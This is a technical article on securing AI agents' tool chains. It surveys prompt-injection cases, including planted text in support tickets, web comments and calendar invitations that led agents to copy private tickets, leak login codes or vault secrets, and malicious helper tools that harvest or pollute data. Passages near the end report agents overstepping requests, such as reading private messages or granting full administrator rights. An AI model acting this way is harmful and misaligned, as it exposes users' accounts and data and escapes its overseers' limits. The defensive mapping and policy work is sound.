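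Proofpoint, which also sells security products, found criminals on underground forums advertising tools for such attacks, though it describes the tools as experimental. These findings show what attackers are attempting, but they don't show that any agent followed a planted instruction, let alone changed an account. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, says that an agent that only summarises pages is a low-risk target, while one that can send email or make payments is a high-risk one.

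No attacker is publicly confirmed to have used an agent's chained calls to create an account at a real company. BodySnatcher, a ServiceNow flaw, is the clearest demonstration that this can happen. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no exploitation when the flaw became public in January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none in the GCVE entry. But CISA made that assessment two days after the entry appeared, so later attacks on customers who were slow to update remain possible.

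The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that there are none than it would be for most kinds of attack, because the chain's logs look legitimate and a company might find the account without connecting it to the agent.

### How the cases compare

Vendors fixed attacks fastest when the attack began with a conventional flaw. ServiceNow needed seven days for BodySnatcher and OpenAI four for the builder link, because in each case a specific piece of software had accepted a request it should have refused. The attacks that relied on planted text had no such single fault. ServiceNow changed its documentation, 1Password and Perplexity added optional settings after about three months, and Perplexity's quick repair of the summary feature was incomplete. Customers can wait for a patch when the flaw is conventional, but with planted text they probably have to decide which tools and websites the agent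 may use, since the vendor may not regard the behaviour as a fault.

The researchers also don't report attack success rates, so the demonstrations show that each chain worked, but not whether the agent complied every time or only occasionally. More such reports are appearing. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

| Case | Entry point | What the chain did | Authority used | Missing control | Vendor's response | Known victims |
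|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher (ServiceNow) | A login flaw that let an outsider pose as an administrator | Created a user, then gave that user the administrator role | The impersonated administrator's | A second factor when linking a sender to an account | Fixed in seven days and removed the stock agent | None reported |
| Workspace Agent Builder (ChatGPT) | A link whose text ran as the employee's own request | Built an agent, switched off its approvals and scheduled it | The employee's connected services | Confirmation before acting on a link, and approval settings the builder could not change | Fixed in four days | None reported |
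| Now Assist (ServiceNow) | Planted text in a support ticket | Called in a stronger agent, which copied a private ticket and in other tests assigned roles | The administrator who started the task | Separation of agents that read tickets from agents that change records | Called the behaviour intended and changed the documentation | None reported |
| Comet and the login code | Planted text in a web comment | Read an address, requested a code, read it in the mailbox and posted both | The user's logged-in websites | No mailbox access during a summary, or confirmation before sensitive steps | Several fixes, still incomplete after publication | None reported |
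| Comet and 1Password | Planted text in a calendar invitation | Read stored passwords, or changed the vault's password and collected its Secret Key | The user's unlocked vault | A rule that keeps the agent out of the vault | Optional settings after about three months | None reported |
| Instagram account recovery (Meta) | A dishonest request to the support assistant | Sent a reset link to the attacker, in press accounts after linking a new address | The support system's power over accounts | A comparison with the address on file | Switched the tool off on the day of discovery | Up to 20,225 people |

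## Mapping the chains an agent makes possible

A map of the possible tool chains would have shown ServiceNow's customers in advance that a harmless agent could call on a powerful one. It traces the routes from text an outsider can write to actions the company wants to control, and for a small agent one person can draw it by hand:

1. List every tool and the credential behind it.
2. Mark the sources, sinks and carriers.
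3. Draw a link wherever one tool's result or effect can feed another tool.
4. Start at each sink and follow the links backwards until they reach a source.
5. Discard chains that cannot happen.
6. Rank the rest by the effect they would have.

The search runs backwards from the sinks because there are too many sequences to examine from the front. The help-desk agent's eight tools form 56 ordered pairs and 1,680 ordered sequences of four different tools. The chain that created the false account used six different tools, and there are 20,160 sequences of that length. An agent with 50 tools has more than 5.5 million sequences of four. Only 420 of the help desk's 1,680 sequences end in one of the sinks, `create_user` or `assign_role`, and in most of those at least one tool passes nothing useful to the next. A backward search skips the sequences that end elsewhere and those with a useless link.

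### The eight tools and their links

| Tool | Credential | Mark | Carrier it reads or writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web` | A search service key with no company access | Source | None |
| `read_mail` | Help-desk mailbox, reading | Source | Mailbox |
| `search_files` | Shared drive, reading | Source if the drive holds outsiders' files | Shared drive |
| `read_file` | Shared drive, reading | Source if the drive holds outsiders' files | Shared drive |
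| `write_file` | Shared drive, writing | Sink if it can overwrite documents others rely on | Shared drive |
| `send_mail` | Help-desk mailbox, sending | Sink | Mailbox, through replies |
| `create_user` | Company directory, administrator | Sink | Directory |
| `assign_role` | Company directory, administrator | Sink | Directory |

The credentials belong on the list because they often allow more than a tool's name suggests. For example, the record-creation tool in the BodySnatcher attack could also create users and assign roles. At the help desk, `create_user` and `assign_role` share an administrator credential. Removing `assign_role` from the agent would leave that credential in place, and any other tool that uses it might still assign roles.

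*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds links between tools by asking a language model, for every ordered pair, whether the first tool's output or side effect could feed the second and whether the first could satisfy a condition the second needs. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, describes each tool by its effects, its possible harms and what it needs before it can run. It links two tools when one's effect meets the other's need. For example, creating a document meets a sharing tool's need for a document to share, but reading a document doesn't give anyone permission to change who can see it.

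These are the main links in the part of the help desk's map that ends in `create_user` and `assign_role`:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | `create_user` | A name and a job |
| `read_file` | `create_user` | The fields the directory requires |
| `create_user` | `assign_role` | The account ID, and the account itself, which must exist first |
| `read_mail` | `assign_role` | The name of an existing account and a job |
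| `read_file` | `assign_role` | The role for each job |
| `search_files` | `read_file` | A file's location |
| `write_file` | `search_files` | A saved file that appears in the results, through the shared drive |
| `write_file` | `read_file` | Saved content, through the shared drive |
| `read_mail` | `write_file` | An attachment |
| `search_web` | `write_file` | A saved web page |

The table leaves out influence that involves no copied value, as when an email only gives the agent a reason to call `create_user`. If the map included every such link, each source would connect to each sink and the map would be little help. It is more practical to draw links for values and conditions, and to note separately which sources and sinks can appear in the same task.

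### Searching backwards from the role assignment

`assign_role` needs an account and a role. The account can come from `create_user`, or it can already exist and appear in an email. The role comes from the onboarding procedure, which the agent opens with `read_file`. The procedure's contents come from the shared drive, where `write_file` may have put an attachment or a web page. Following these links back to the mailbox gives three chains:

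- `read_mail` → `create_user` → `assign_role`. This is the core of the false account. `search_files` and `read_file` only supply details along the way.
- `read_mail` → `assign_role`. A contractor who already has an ordinary account writes in and asks for an administrator role.
- `read_mail` → `write_file` → `read_file` → `assign_role`. The agent saves an attachment among the onboarding documents, and a later task takes the role for a job from it.

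Only the first of these chains appeared in the original example. If the company had responded to the false account by checking the personnel system before `create_user`, the other two would still work, because neither calls that tool. All three end in `assign_role`, so the company needs a check there too.

The next step, discarding implausible chains, is the easiest to get wrong. A chain that no employee would ask for, such as one from `search_web` to `create_user`, can still occur because planted instructions can take an agent far from its task, as when Comet fetched a login code while summarising a web page. It is safer to discard a chain only if something prevents it, for example if the agent never has both tools in the same task.

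Zha and colleagues provide some evidence of how many real chains filtering removes. Their system discards proposed vulnerabilities that lack enough support in the tools' code. On 100 sampled sets of tools, it reported 20 chains with the filters on, and analysts confirmed 19. With the filters off, it reported 96 and they confirmed 27. The filters left far fewer chains to check but also removed eight real ones. Checking the extra chains by hand is probably worthwhile for an agent with eight tools but may not be possible for one with hundreds.

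Chains should be ranked first by their effect. At the help desk, an administrator role ranks highest, followed by an ordinary account and then a document sent outside the company. Among chains with the same effect, those that more people can start should rank higher. Anyone can send the email that starts the first chain, while starting the second requires an existing account.

### Automating the search

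ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, automates this search for developers and then tests the chains it finds. It first searches each tool's code for sinks, which are functions that run commands or code, make network requests, fill in templates or query databases. A tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't count as a sink. In 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, ChainFuzzer found 199 sinks.

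ChainFuzzer works backwards from each sink, linking two tools wherever a field returned by one fits a parameter of the other or a carrier could connect them. These rules produce too many links, since two tools may both handle text and have nothing else in common. A language model therefore discards chains that don't make sense as a task, such as one from a tool that summarises documents to a tool that creates a database index. This left 2,388 chains, or about 119 per application.

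The researchers checked ten chains from each application by hand. Of the 740 links in these 200 chains, 714 (96.49%) were correct, and 183 of the chains (91.50%) had every link correct. Most of the chains ChainFuzzer reports are therefore real, but the check doesn't show how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether an agent is safe.

A real chain is a vulnerability only if the agent follows it and the final tool handles its input unsafely. To test this, ChainFuzzer first writes a request intended to make the agent follow the chain, compares the agent's calls with the planned ones, and revises the request until the agent succeeds five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. ChainFuzzer then puts a harmful test value where untrusted text could enter and checks whether the dangerous operation happens at the end.

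The researchers confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, of which 302 needed more than one tool. With the search for chains switched off, they found only 63. The 365 include cases in which the model refused the first attempts, and without the step that dealt with refusals, the count fell to 132. The total is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in the tools than of how often an attack would succeed.

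A malicious user triggered 225 of the vulnerabilities, and planted content triggered the other 140. The help desk's false request belongs with the smaller group. Command execution accounts for 121 of the vulnerabilities, network requests for 97, code execution for 79, database queries for 45 and templates for 23. None of ChainFuzzer's tests checks for a new account or role, so in its current form it would be little use against the help desk's false request. A developer could add account administration to the list of sinks, along with a test that checks the directory afterwards. The method requires the tools' source code, so it suits the people who build an agent better than a company that buys one. Testing all 20 applications took only 68 hours on a single computer.

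Zha and colleagues worked at a larger scale, searching 10,121 MCP servers (programs that each offer tools to agents) with 90,200 tools in total. The search produced 8,422 reports of dangerous chains, most of which remain unconfirmed. Analysts confirmed 19 chains, which came from nine of the 100 servers in the sample. When they ran the last tool of each chain alone, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges, none of the 19 effects occurred. A review that tested those final tools separately would probably have missed all 19 chains.

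They also gave the same language model the servers' code and asked it to find vulnerabilities without a map. It found six confirmed chains, all of which the mapping had also found. Some of the other chains it proposed had no file or value that could connect the tools.

Zha and colleagues considered chains of at most four tools. The false account took six calls, but this limit wouldn't have excluded it, because `read_mail`, `create_user` and `assign_role` already form a chain of three. A bigger limitation is that they mapped each server separately. The help desk's mail, files and directory could easily come from three different servers, in which case no single server's map would contain the chain. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) warns that attackers can build chains across servers as well as within them. It identified 5,666 of 12,230 MCP tools as potentially risky, so an agent connected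 to several servers is likely to have some.

### Third-party tools that insert themselves

A tool from an outside developer can become part of chains that nobody planned. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, calls this cross-tool harvesting and polluting. The attacker describes the malicious tool as a helper that prepares a popular tool's input or checks its output. The agent then calls the helper whenever it uses the popular tool.

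In one example, researchers started with a real tool that finds financial news but needs a company's stock symbol instead of its name. They added a tool described as converting names into symbols, and the agent called it first, even though the model could have supplied the symbols itself. A malicious tool in that position can harvest data by taking it as an argument, or pollute the results by changing the values it returns.

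At the help desk, a tool described as checking new usernames would probably run just before `create_user`, where it would receive the person's details and could alter them. A tool described as checking sign-in links would run just after and receive the link. The mapper should therefore mark every third-party tool as both a source and a sink, whatever its stated purpose, and link it to every tool it could plausibly help. Adding one tool raises the number of four-tool sequences at the help desk from 1,680 to 3,024.

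Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to see how many existing tools attract such helpers. For each tool, Chord writes realistic tasks and two malicious helpers, one meant to run before the tool and one after. It tries each helper on five different tasks, restarting the agent every time, and revises helpers that succeed in fewer than three. If a helper gets into the chain, Chord runs further sets of five tests to see whether the helper can harvest or pollute data.

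The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or complicated outside systems. Helpers got into the chain for 50 of the 66, harvested data from 48 and polluted the data of 45. The results were similar in the two frameworks, with 27 of 37 tools affected in LangChain and 23 of 29 in LlamaIndex.

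A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one attack in five succeeded, so the totals are higher than they would be under a stricter rule. But among the vulnerable tools, the median success rate was 100% for malicious helpers that ran before the tool. For those that ran after it, the median was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Every test began with the malicious helper already installed, so the study didn't measure how likely a company is to install one.

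Existing defences against prompt injection didn't help much. On a sample of ten tools, helpers placed before the tool succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and 60% to 77% of the time with one of four defences. Such defences mostly detect text that doesn't fit the task, but a helper's output fits it well. The more capable of the three models tested were easier to mislead. Helpers placed before the tool succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o and 26% with the much smaller Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to infer that one tool should run before another. All three models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

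### How a map goes wrong

People mapping chains probably miss carriers more often than anything else. Most would think of the shared drive, but Zha and colleagues also list temporary folders, environment variables (settings that programs on a computer share), database records and browser state. At the help desk, the mailbox is also a carrier. Suppose the agent forwards a stranger's message to an employee with `send_mail` and the employee replies. `read_mail` then returns the stranger's text inside the employee's message, and a rule that trusts internal senders would accept it.

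Automated code analysis doesn't solve this problem. The system described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) found 23,866 potentially security-relevant operations in 65 collections of agent code, but it found evidence of where the input came from for only 9,821 of them (41.15%). Some of the others may have no outside input, but the analysis can't distinguish those from the ones whose source it missed. Developers can use the benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) to test whether their own analysis catches hidden carriers. Its 400 scenarios include content that returns in a later session or reaches a different agent. In half of the scenarios, the outsider's content influences the sink.

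A map that is correct when drawn can also be wrong a month later. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link Claude and ChatGPT to other companies' services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them (37%) changed in that time. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10. According to PromptArmor, users rarely received a notification or a new request for consent.

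Many of these changes must have been harmless, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them. The most serious changes for a map are those that turn something the reviewer marked as safe into a sink. PromptArmor found 21 connectors that started as read-only and later gained tools that create, edit or delete data. Twelve individual tools also went from read-only to able to write. Connectors requested 86 new permissions, any of which could make the list of credentials out of date.

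Rewritten descriptions are easier to overlook. PromptArmor counted 1,127 of them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a new description alone can change which tools an agent calls and in what order. Li and colleagues also point out that some tools load their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so the model may read different text from what a reviewer approved. A company can save the tool list, descriptions, inputs and permissions with the map, compare them with the live versions each time the agent starts, and redraw the map when they differ.

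General-purpose tools can make the map useless for deciding where to put checks. If the help-desk agent gained a tool that could run any command, that tool could read and write files, contact outside servers and perhaps change the directory. It would have links to and from everything, so every source would be one step away from every sink. Checks inside such a tool are also easy to defeat by accident. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool refuses certain commands, but nothing checks the contents of the files it runs.

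### What no general procedure can decide

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every set of permissions, whether an outsider could obtain administrator rights.

In their model, a table records who has which rights to what, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user or object. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. The question is whether any series of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a particular right. Since every useful system lets some people grant rights, an analyst first removes trusted users from the table and then asks whether the others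 could cause a leak.

The proof shows that such a system can simulate any computer program. A row of users represents the memory cells of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, and each user's rights represent the contents of one cell. Commands change the rights as the machine would change its memory. The right in question leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can decide for every machine whether that will happen.

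This rules out a single procedure that works for all systems, but Harrison and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They also prove that a procedure exists when each command performs only one operation. In that case, the shortest series of commands leading to a leak is at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands long, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of users and *o* the number of objects, including the users. With two kinds of right, three users and five objects, the limit is 49 commands, so a program can search all the possibilities.

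The help desk is close to this simple case. If `create_user` only adds an account and `assign_role` only adds one role, each performs a single operation and the procedure applies. If `create_user` also gives the new account ordinary access, as it would at most companies, it performs two operations and this guarantee no longer holds. The help desk may still be simple enough to prove safe by hand. Without `create_user`, the question would be decidable again, as long as no other tool created accounts or objects. But Harrison and colleagues show that the answer for such systems can take impractically long to compute as the table grows.

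The problem is therefore not hopeless for an agent with a small, fixed set of tools, but a search that stops at four tools and finds nothing doesn't rule out longer chains. A full proof would hold whatever the language model did, because the formal model allows commands to run in any order. However, it would cover only changes to rights. When Comet posted a user's login code in a public comment, an attacker could take over the account without changing any entry in the table of rights.

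## Limiting what each tool may do

A per-tool policy limits who may call a tool and with which arguments, and software outside the model enforces it. At the help desk, a small program between the agent and the company directory could check the personnel system before allowing a `create_user` call.

A company could put the same rule in the agent's instructions, which is easier but much weaker. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose instructions forbid certain changes, such as cancelling a non-refundable reservation, while the tools accept any well-formed call. When the model overlooks the instruction, the cancellation goes through and no tool reports an error. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that three models did not reliably obey when given an explicit list of permitted tools and told directly not to use any others.

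### Removing tools and narrowing the rest

The simplest restriction is to leave out tools the task doesn't need. For example, an agent handling onboarding mail doesn't need `search_web`. Something other than the mail has to determine the type of task, such as a menu from which the technician picks "onboarding". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway hides from the model any tool that the company's policies would always refuse.

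The tools that remain should do as little as possible. An agent can have a tool that creates only ordinary user accounts, instead of one that can create any record, like the tool in the BodySnatcher attack. If the code for `create_user` writes only to the list of users and accepts no argument for a role, no wording in an email can make the tool create an administrator.

Each remaining argument may need its own limit. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If a policy only lists the tool as permitted, the model can still pay anyone. ToolFence therefore marks the arguments that carry authority, such as the recipient, and limits them. For `create_user`, these arguments include the login name and the contact address, but not the telephone extension, since a wrong one would do little harm. For `assign_role`, both the account and the role matter.

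### Credentials tied to the person who asked

The help desk's shared administrator credential works at any hour, for any task. A safer system issues a credential only when a technician signs in and starts a task. The credential names the technician, the agent and the permitted operation, and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. The gateway checks the policy and then attaches the credential to the call, so the credential never enters the model's input, where planted text could lead the agent to reveal it. The directory's log then shows which technician the agent was working for.

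Such a credential should allow only what both the technician and the agent may do. If it carried all the technician's rights, an agent that an administrator asked for a summary could also change records, as happened with the planted support ticket at ServiceNow. ServiceNow lets a company filter the roles an agent inherits from the person who starts it. A filter that passed on only the right to read tickets would probably have stopped that attack.

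ServiceNow also offers an "AI user" identity, whose roles stay the same whoever invokes the agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that the platform first checks the access of the person who invoked the agent, then runs the agent under its configured identity. The role filter doesn't apply to AI users. If many employees can invoke an agent that runs as a powerful AI user, the agent can become a confused deputy, so the AI user's roles need the same scrutiny as an administrator's.

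These measures limit how long a stolen credential works and what else a misled agent can do. They don't stop the false contractor, because the technician who started the task is allowed to create accounts.

### A policy for `create_user` and `assign_role`

The following policy puts these limits together. The numbers are examples, and a company would set its own from its busiest ordinary day.

```
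BY DEFAULT
  refuse the call
  treat a failed lookup as a refusal

create_user(name, login, contact)
  credential: ACCOUNTS
    can create ordinary accounts, cannot assign roles
    names the signed-in technician, expires after 15 minutes
  entry = the personnel entry with this name AND this contact address
  allow only if
    login is at one of the company's own mail domains
    exactly one entry matches
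    a manager other than the technician approved the entry
    the entry has no account yet
    the agent has created fewer than 10 accounts today
  after creating the account
    link it to the entry
    give the agent the account ID, but no sign-in link
    have the directory send the link to the entry's contact address

assign_role(account, role)
  credential: ROLES
    can assign standard roles, cannot create accounts
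    names the signed-in technician, expires after 15 minutes
  entry = the personnel entry linked to this account
  refuse if
    role is on the privileged list
  allow only if
    role is on the standard list
    the entry includes this role
    the agent has assigned fewer than 20 roles today
```

Because the default is to refuse, a newly added tool can't run until somebody writes a rule for it. `assign_role` already accepts only standard roles, but the privileged list protects against an employee adding an administrator role to the standard list by mistake. The daily counts have to be stored outside the agent, and the software must reserve a place in the count before each call runs. Otherwise, several copies of the agent could each read a count of nine accounts and create a tenth.

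When the false request arrives, the agent reads the email and the onboarding procedure as before. It then calls `create_user` with the contractor's name, a login at the company's contractor domain and the outside address. The domain is acceptable, the technician may create accounts, and the agent has created only three that day. But the personnel system has no entry for this person, so the policy blocks the call and the stranger gets no account, role or link.

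If the stranger used a real contractor's name, the contact address would not match. If the stranger also supplied the new contractor's private address, the policy would allow the call, but the directory would send the link to the real contractor. The stranger would only have sped up the creation of an account the company had already approved.

The honest contractor's name and private address match the entry her manager approved last week. The agent creates her account, and the directory sends her the link. The agent then tries to assign the administrator role named in the procedure, but the policy blocks it. The agent can give her the standard contractor role listed in her entry, but an employee has to grant the administrator role in the directory. She can sign in that morning but may not be able to maintain any servers until the afternoon. The policy would also block her account if her manager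 had misspelled her address.

When a tool refuses a request, the detailed reason should go to the technician, and the agent should be told only that the technician must take over. If the agent is told that the address doesn't match, it may pass this on to the sender, who can try another address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial. A refusal at `create_user` would be little use if the agent had a second tool that could write to the directory.

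### Progent

Someone has to write rules for each tool, and what the agent needs changes with the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write many of the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message so that the agent can continue in another way.

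The main example shows why a policy may need to change during a task. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. At first, the agent only needs to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both the colleague's list and the planted instruction require more permissions, and both reach the agent through tool results.

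Progent's policy model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before reading any outside text. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need changing, without seeing the call's result. A model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if the answer is yes.

A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the two policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. A proposal that removes twenty permissions and adds one still requires approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if planted text influences the model that proposes the policy, because the text can't change the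 result of the solver's check.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

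These results provide little evidence about the solver, because the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They mainly measure how well the policy model, GPT-4o, chose permissions. Without any updates, the initial policy had already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few to consider.

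GPT-4o is now an old model, but the method also helped agents that were already hard to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

A policy generated by Progent for the help desk would probably allow the false account. The technician asks the agent to clear the onboarding requests, and the names are in the mail, so the policy has to permit `create_user` before the names are known. After the agent reads the mail, an update could narrow the permission to the names found there, but these would include the false contractor's. Shi and colleagues state that Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They excluded two such AgentDojo attacks, in which planted text steered the agent to a different, legitimate hotel.

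Progent lets a company add fixed rules by hand, which the model's policies cannot loosen. The help desk's limits belong in these rules. The rules' conditions apply to a call's own arguments, so the company would have to supply a list of approved names and addresses from the personnel system.

### How far to trust policies written by models

*Sapien* (2026) makes a stronger case for automation. It turns the user's request into a detailed policy and argues that current models can provide strong protection across varied tasks without people writing or auditing the rules. It tests security by checking whether the policy permits any attack by a completely hijacked agent, which is more demanding than testing a fixed list of attacks. However, the policy still depends on the request, and a request such as "clear the onboarding mail" doesn't mention the personnel system.

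*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found frequent errors when a model translated written access policies into code in a single attempt. For policies meant to deny something, 62.5% of the results had incorrect denial rules. Many lacked an active rule denying the action. In a system that refuses by default, this mistake would stay hidden until someone added a broader permission that covered the same action. Conditions on ownership were missing from 60% of the policies that needed them. In one typical error, access for "the assigned nurse" became access for every nurse.

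All of these policies could pass a syntax check, so developers have added stricter checks. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model to draft policies from tool descriptions, records of legitimate tasks, and attacks that earlier policies failed to stop. It deploys a new set of policies only after a solver finds no way for them to violate security requirements fixed beforehand.

AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language, which a model translates into Cedar, AWS's policy language. The software checks that the tools and arguments exist, then looks for rules that allow everything or can never apply. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a second condition to an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. The exception then applies to fewer orders, even though the change looks stricter, and an order for 73 of these products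 gets a discount it would not have received before.

A solver cannot add a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the help desk's draft policy matched names but not contact addresses, it could be consistent and run correctly but still let an account go to a stranger. *ToolGuardian* (2026) says that its own rules always give the same answer but may be wrong or incomplete. A model can reasonably draft the policy, but someone who understands onboarding should write the requirements and test the policy on both the false and the honest request before using it.

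### Policy engines in current products

Companies no longer have to build all of this themselves. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the release of its policy engine on 3 March 2026. The engine checks tool calls at the gateway, outside the agent's code, and refuses them by default. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule forbidding a call overrides any rule permitting it, and that each decision depends on the caller, the tool, its arguments and the details in the caller's login token.

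Cedar has no stateful operations, so it cannot keep a daily count. The help desk would need separate code to maintain the count and look up the personnel entry, either in the tool or in a step before the policy check. The engine also checks only calls that go through the gateway, so the policy doesn't apply if the agent can reach the directory another way.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a simpler system, in which administrators set each tool to run without approval, run only with the user's approval, or never run. GitLab sorts tools into read, write and delete categories. `write_file` and `assign_role` would both be write tools, so a help desk using these categories would have to set them separately. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex also have permission rules that their software enforces.

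Buyers need to check which actions a product's controls cover. In review mode, Azure SRE Agent, which maintains cloud systems, shows buttons to approve or deny infrastructure changes. Microsoft says the agent can still send emails and post to Teams without this approval, unless the customer adds separate policies for those tools. In a help desk with the same arrangement, nobody would review calls to `send_mail`.

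### What an approver needs to see

Human approval is the usual safeguard when a policy doesn't determine whether a call is allowed, but the approver needs to see more than the email's claims. The approval screen should show the exact name, login, contact address and role, and the source of each. For the false request, it would show that the address came from an outsider's email and is not in any personnel entry. The software that will run the call has to produce this screen, because an agent misled by planted text may misdescribe the call. If an argument changes after approval, the software should request approval again.

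*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows what went into the file.

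Eighty volunteers each judged six legitimate and six harmful requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
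| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing approvers the exact arguments helped them catch harmful requests, and so did showing the history. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on links across several steps, approvers accepted 7 of 30 harmful requests on each of these two screens. Even with the best screen, they accepted almost a quarter of the harmful requests overall, and half of all the requests in the test were harmful. Approvers who rarely see a harmful request would probably be less alert.

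### Habituation

Everyday use supports that concern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, and users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default in which a model checks commands instead of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. In one case at Anthropic, it stopped Claude from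 assigning full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People can also get tired of prompts and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so a user who approved a short command could be approving whatever was in the script it ran.

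Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually let through 40.3% of these extra actions. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about.

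The second comparison isn't entirely fair, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw. The actions also came from an overeager agent, not an attacker, and some may have seemed useful. But a rule that requires approval only postpones the decision, and the people in this study often decided badly. The help desk should refuse what it can in advance and save approvals for rare, serious calls such as granting an administrator role.

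### Supervised execution and forged clicks

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* explains that a company setting up a tool can choose supervised execution, which requires a person to approve the tool's actions. A system-wide setting, off by default, can override this choice. According to AppOmni, when the setting is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools without approval. If a help desk turned the setting on, letting its agent run `search_files` without approval would also remove the approval requirement from `assign_role`.

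The approval also has to come from the right person. In the BodySnatcher attack, the outsider supplied it.

Software can also imitate the user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, offered nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. A click was supposed to show that the user wanted to start a task. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security found that the agent never checked whether a person had made the click, as Constantin reports. Another browser extension could therefore forge a click and start a task.

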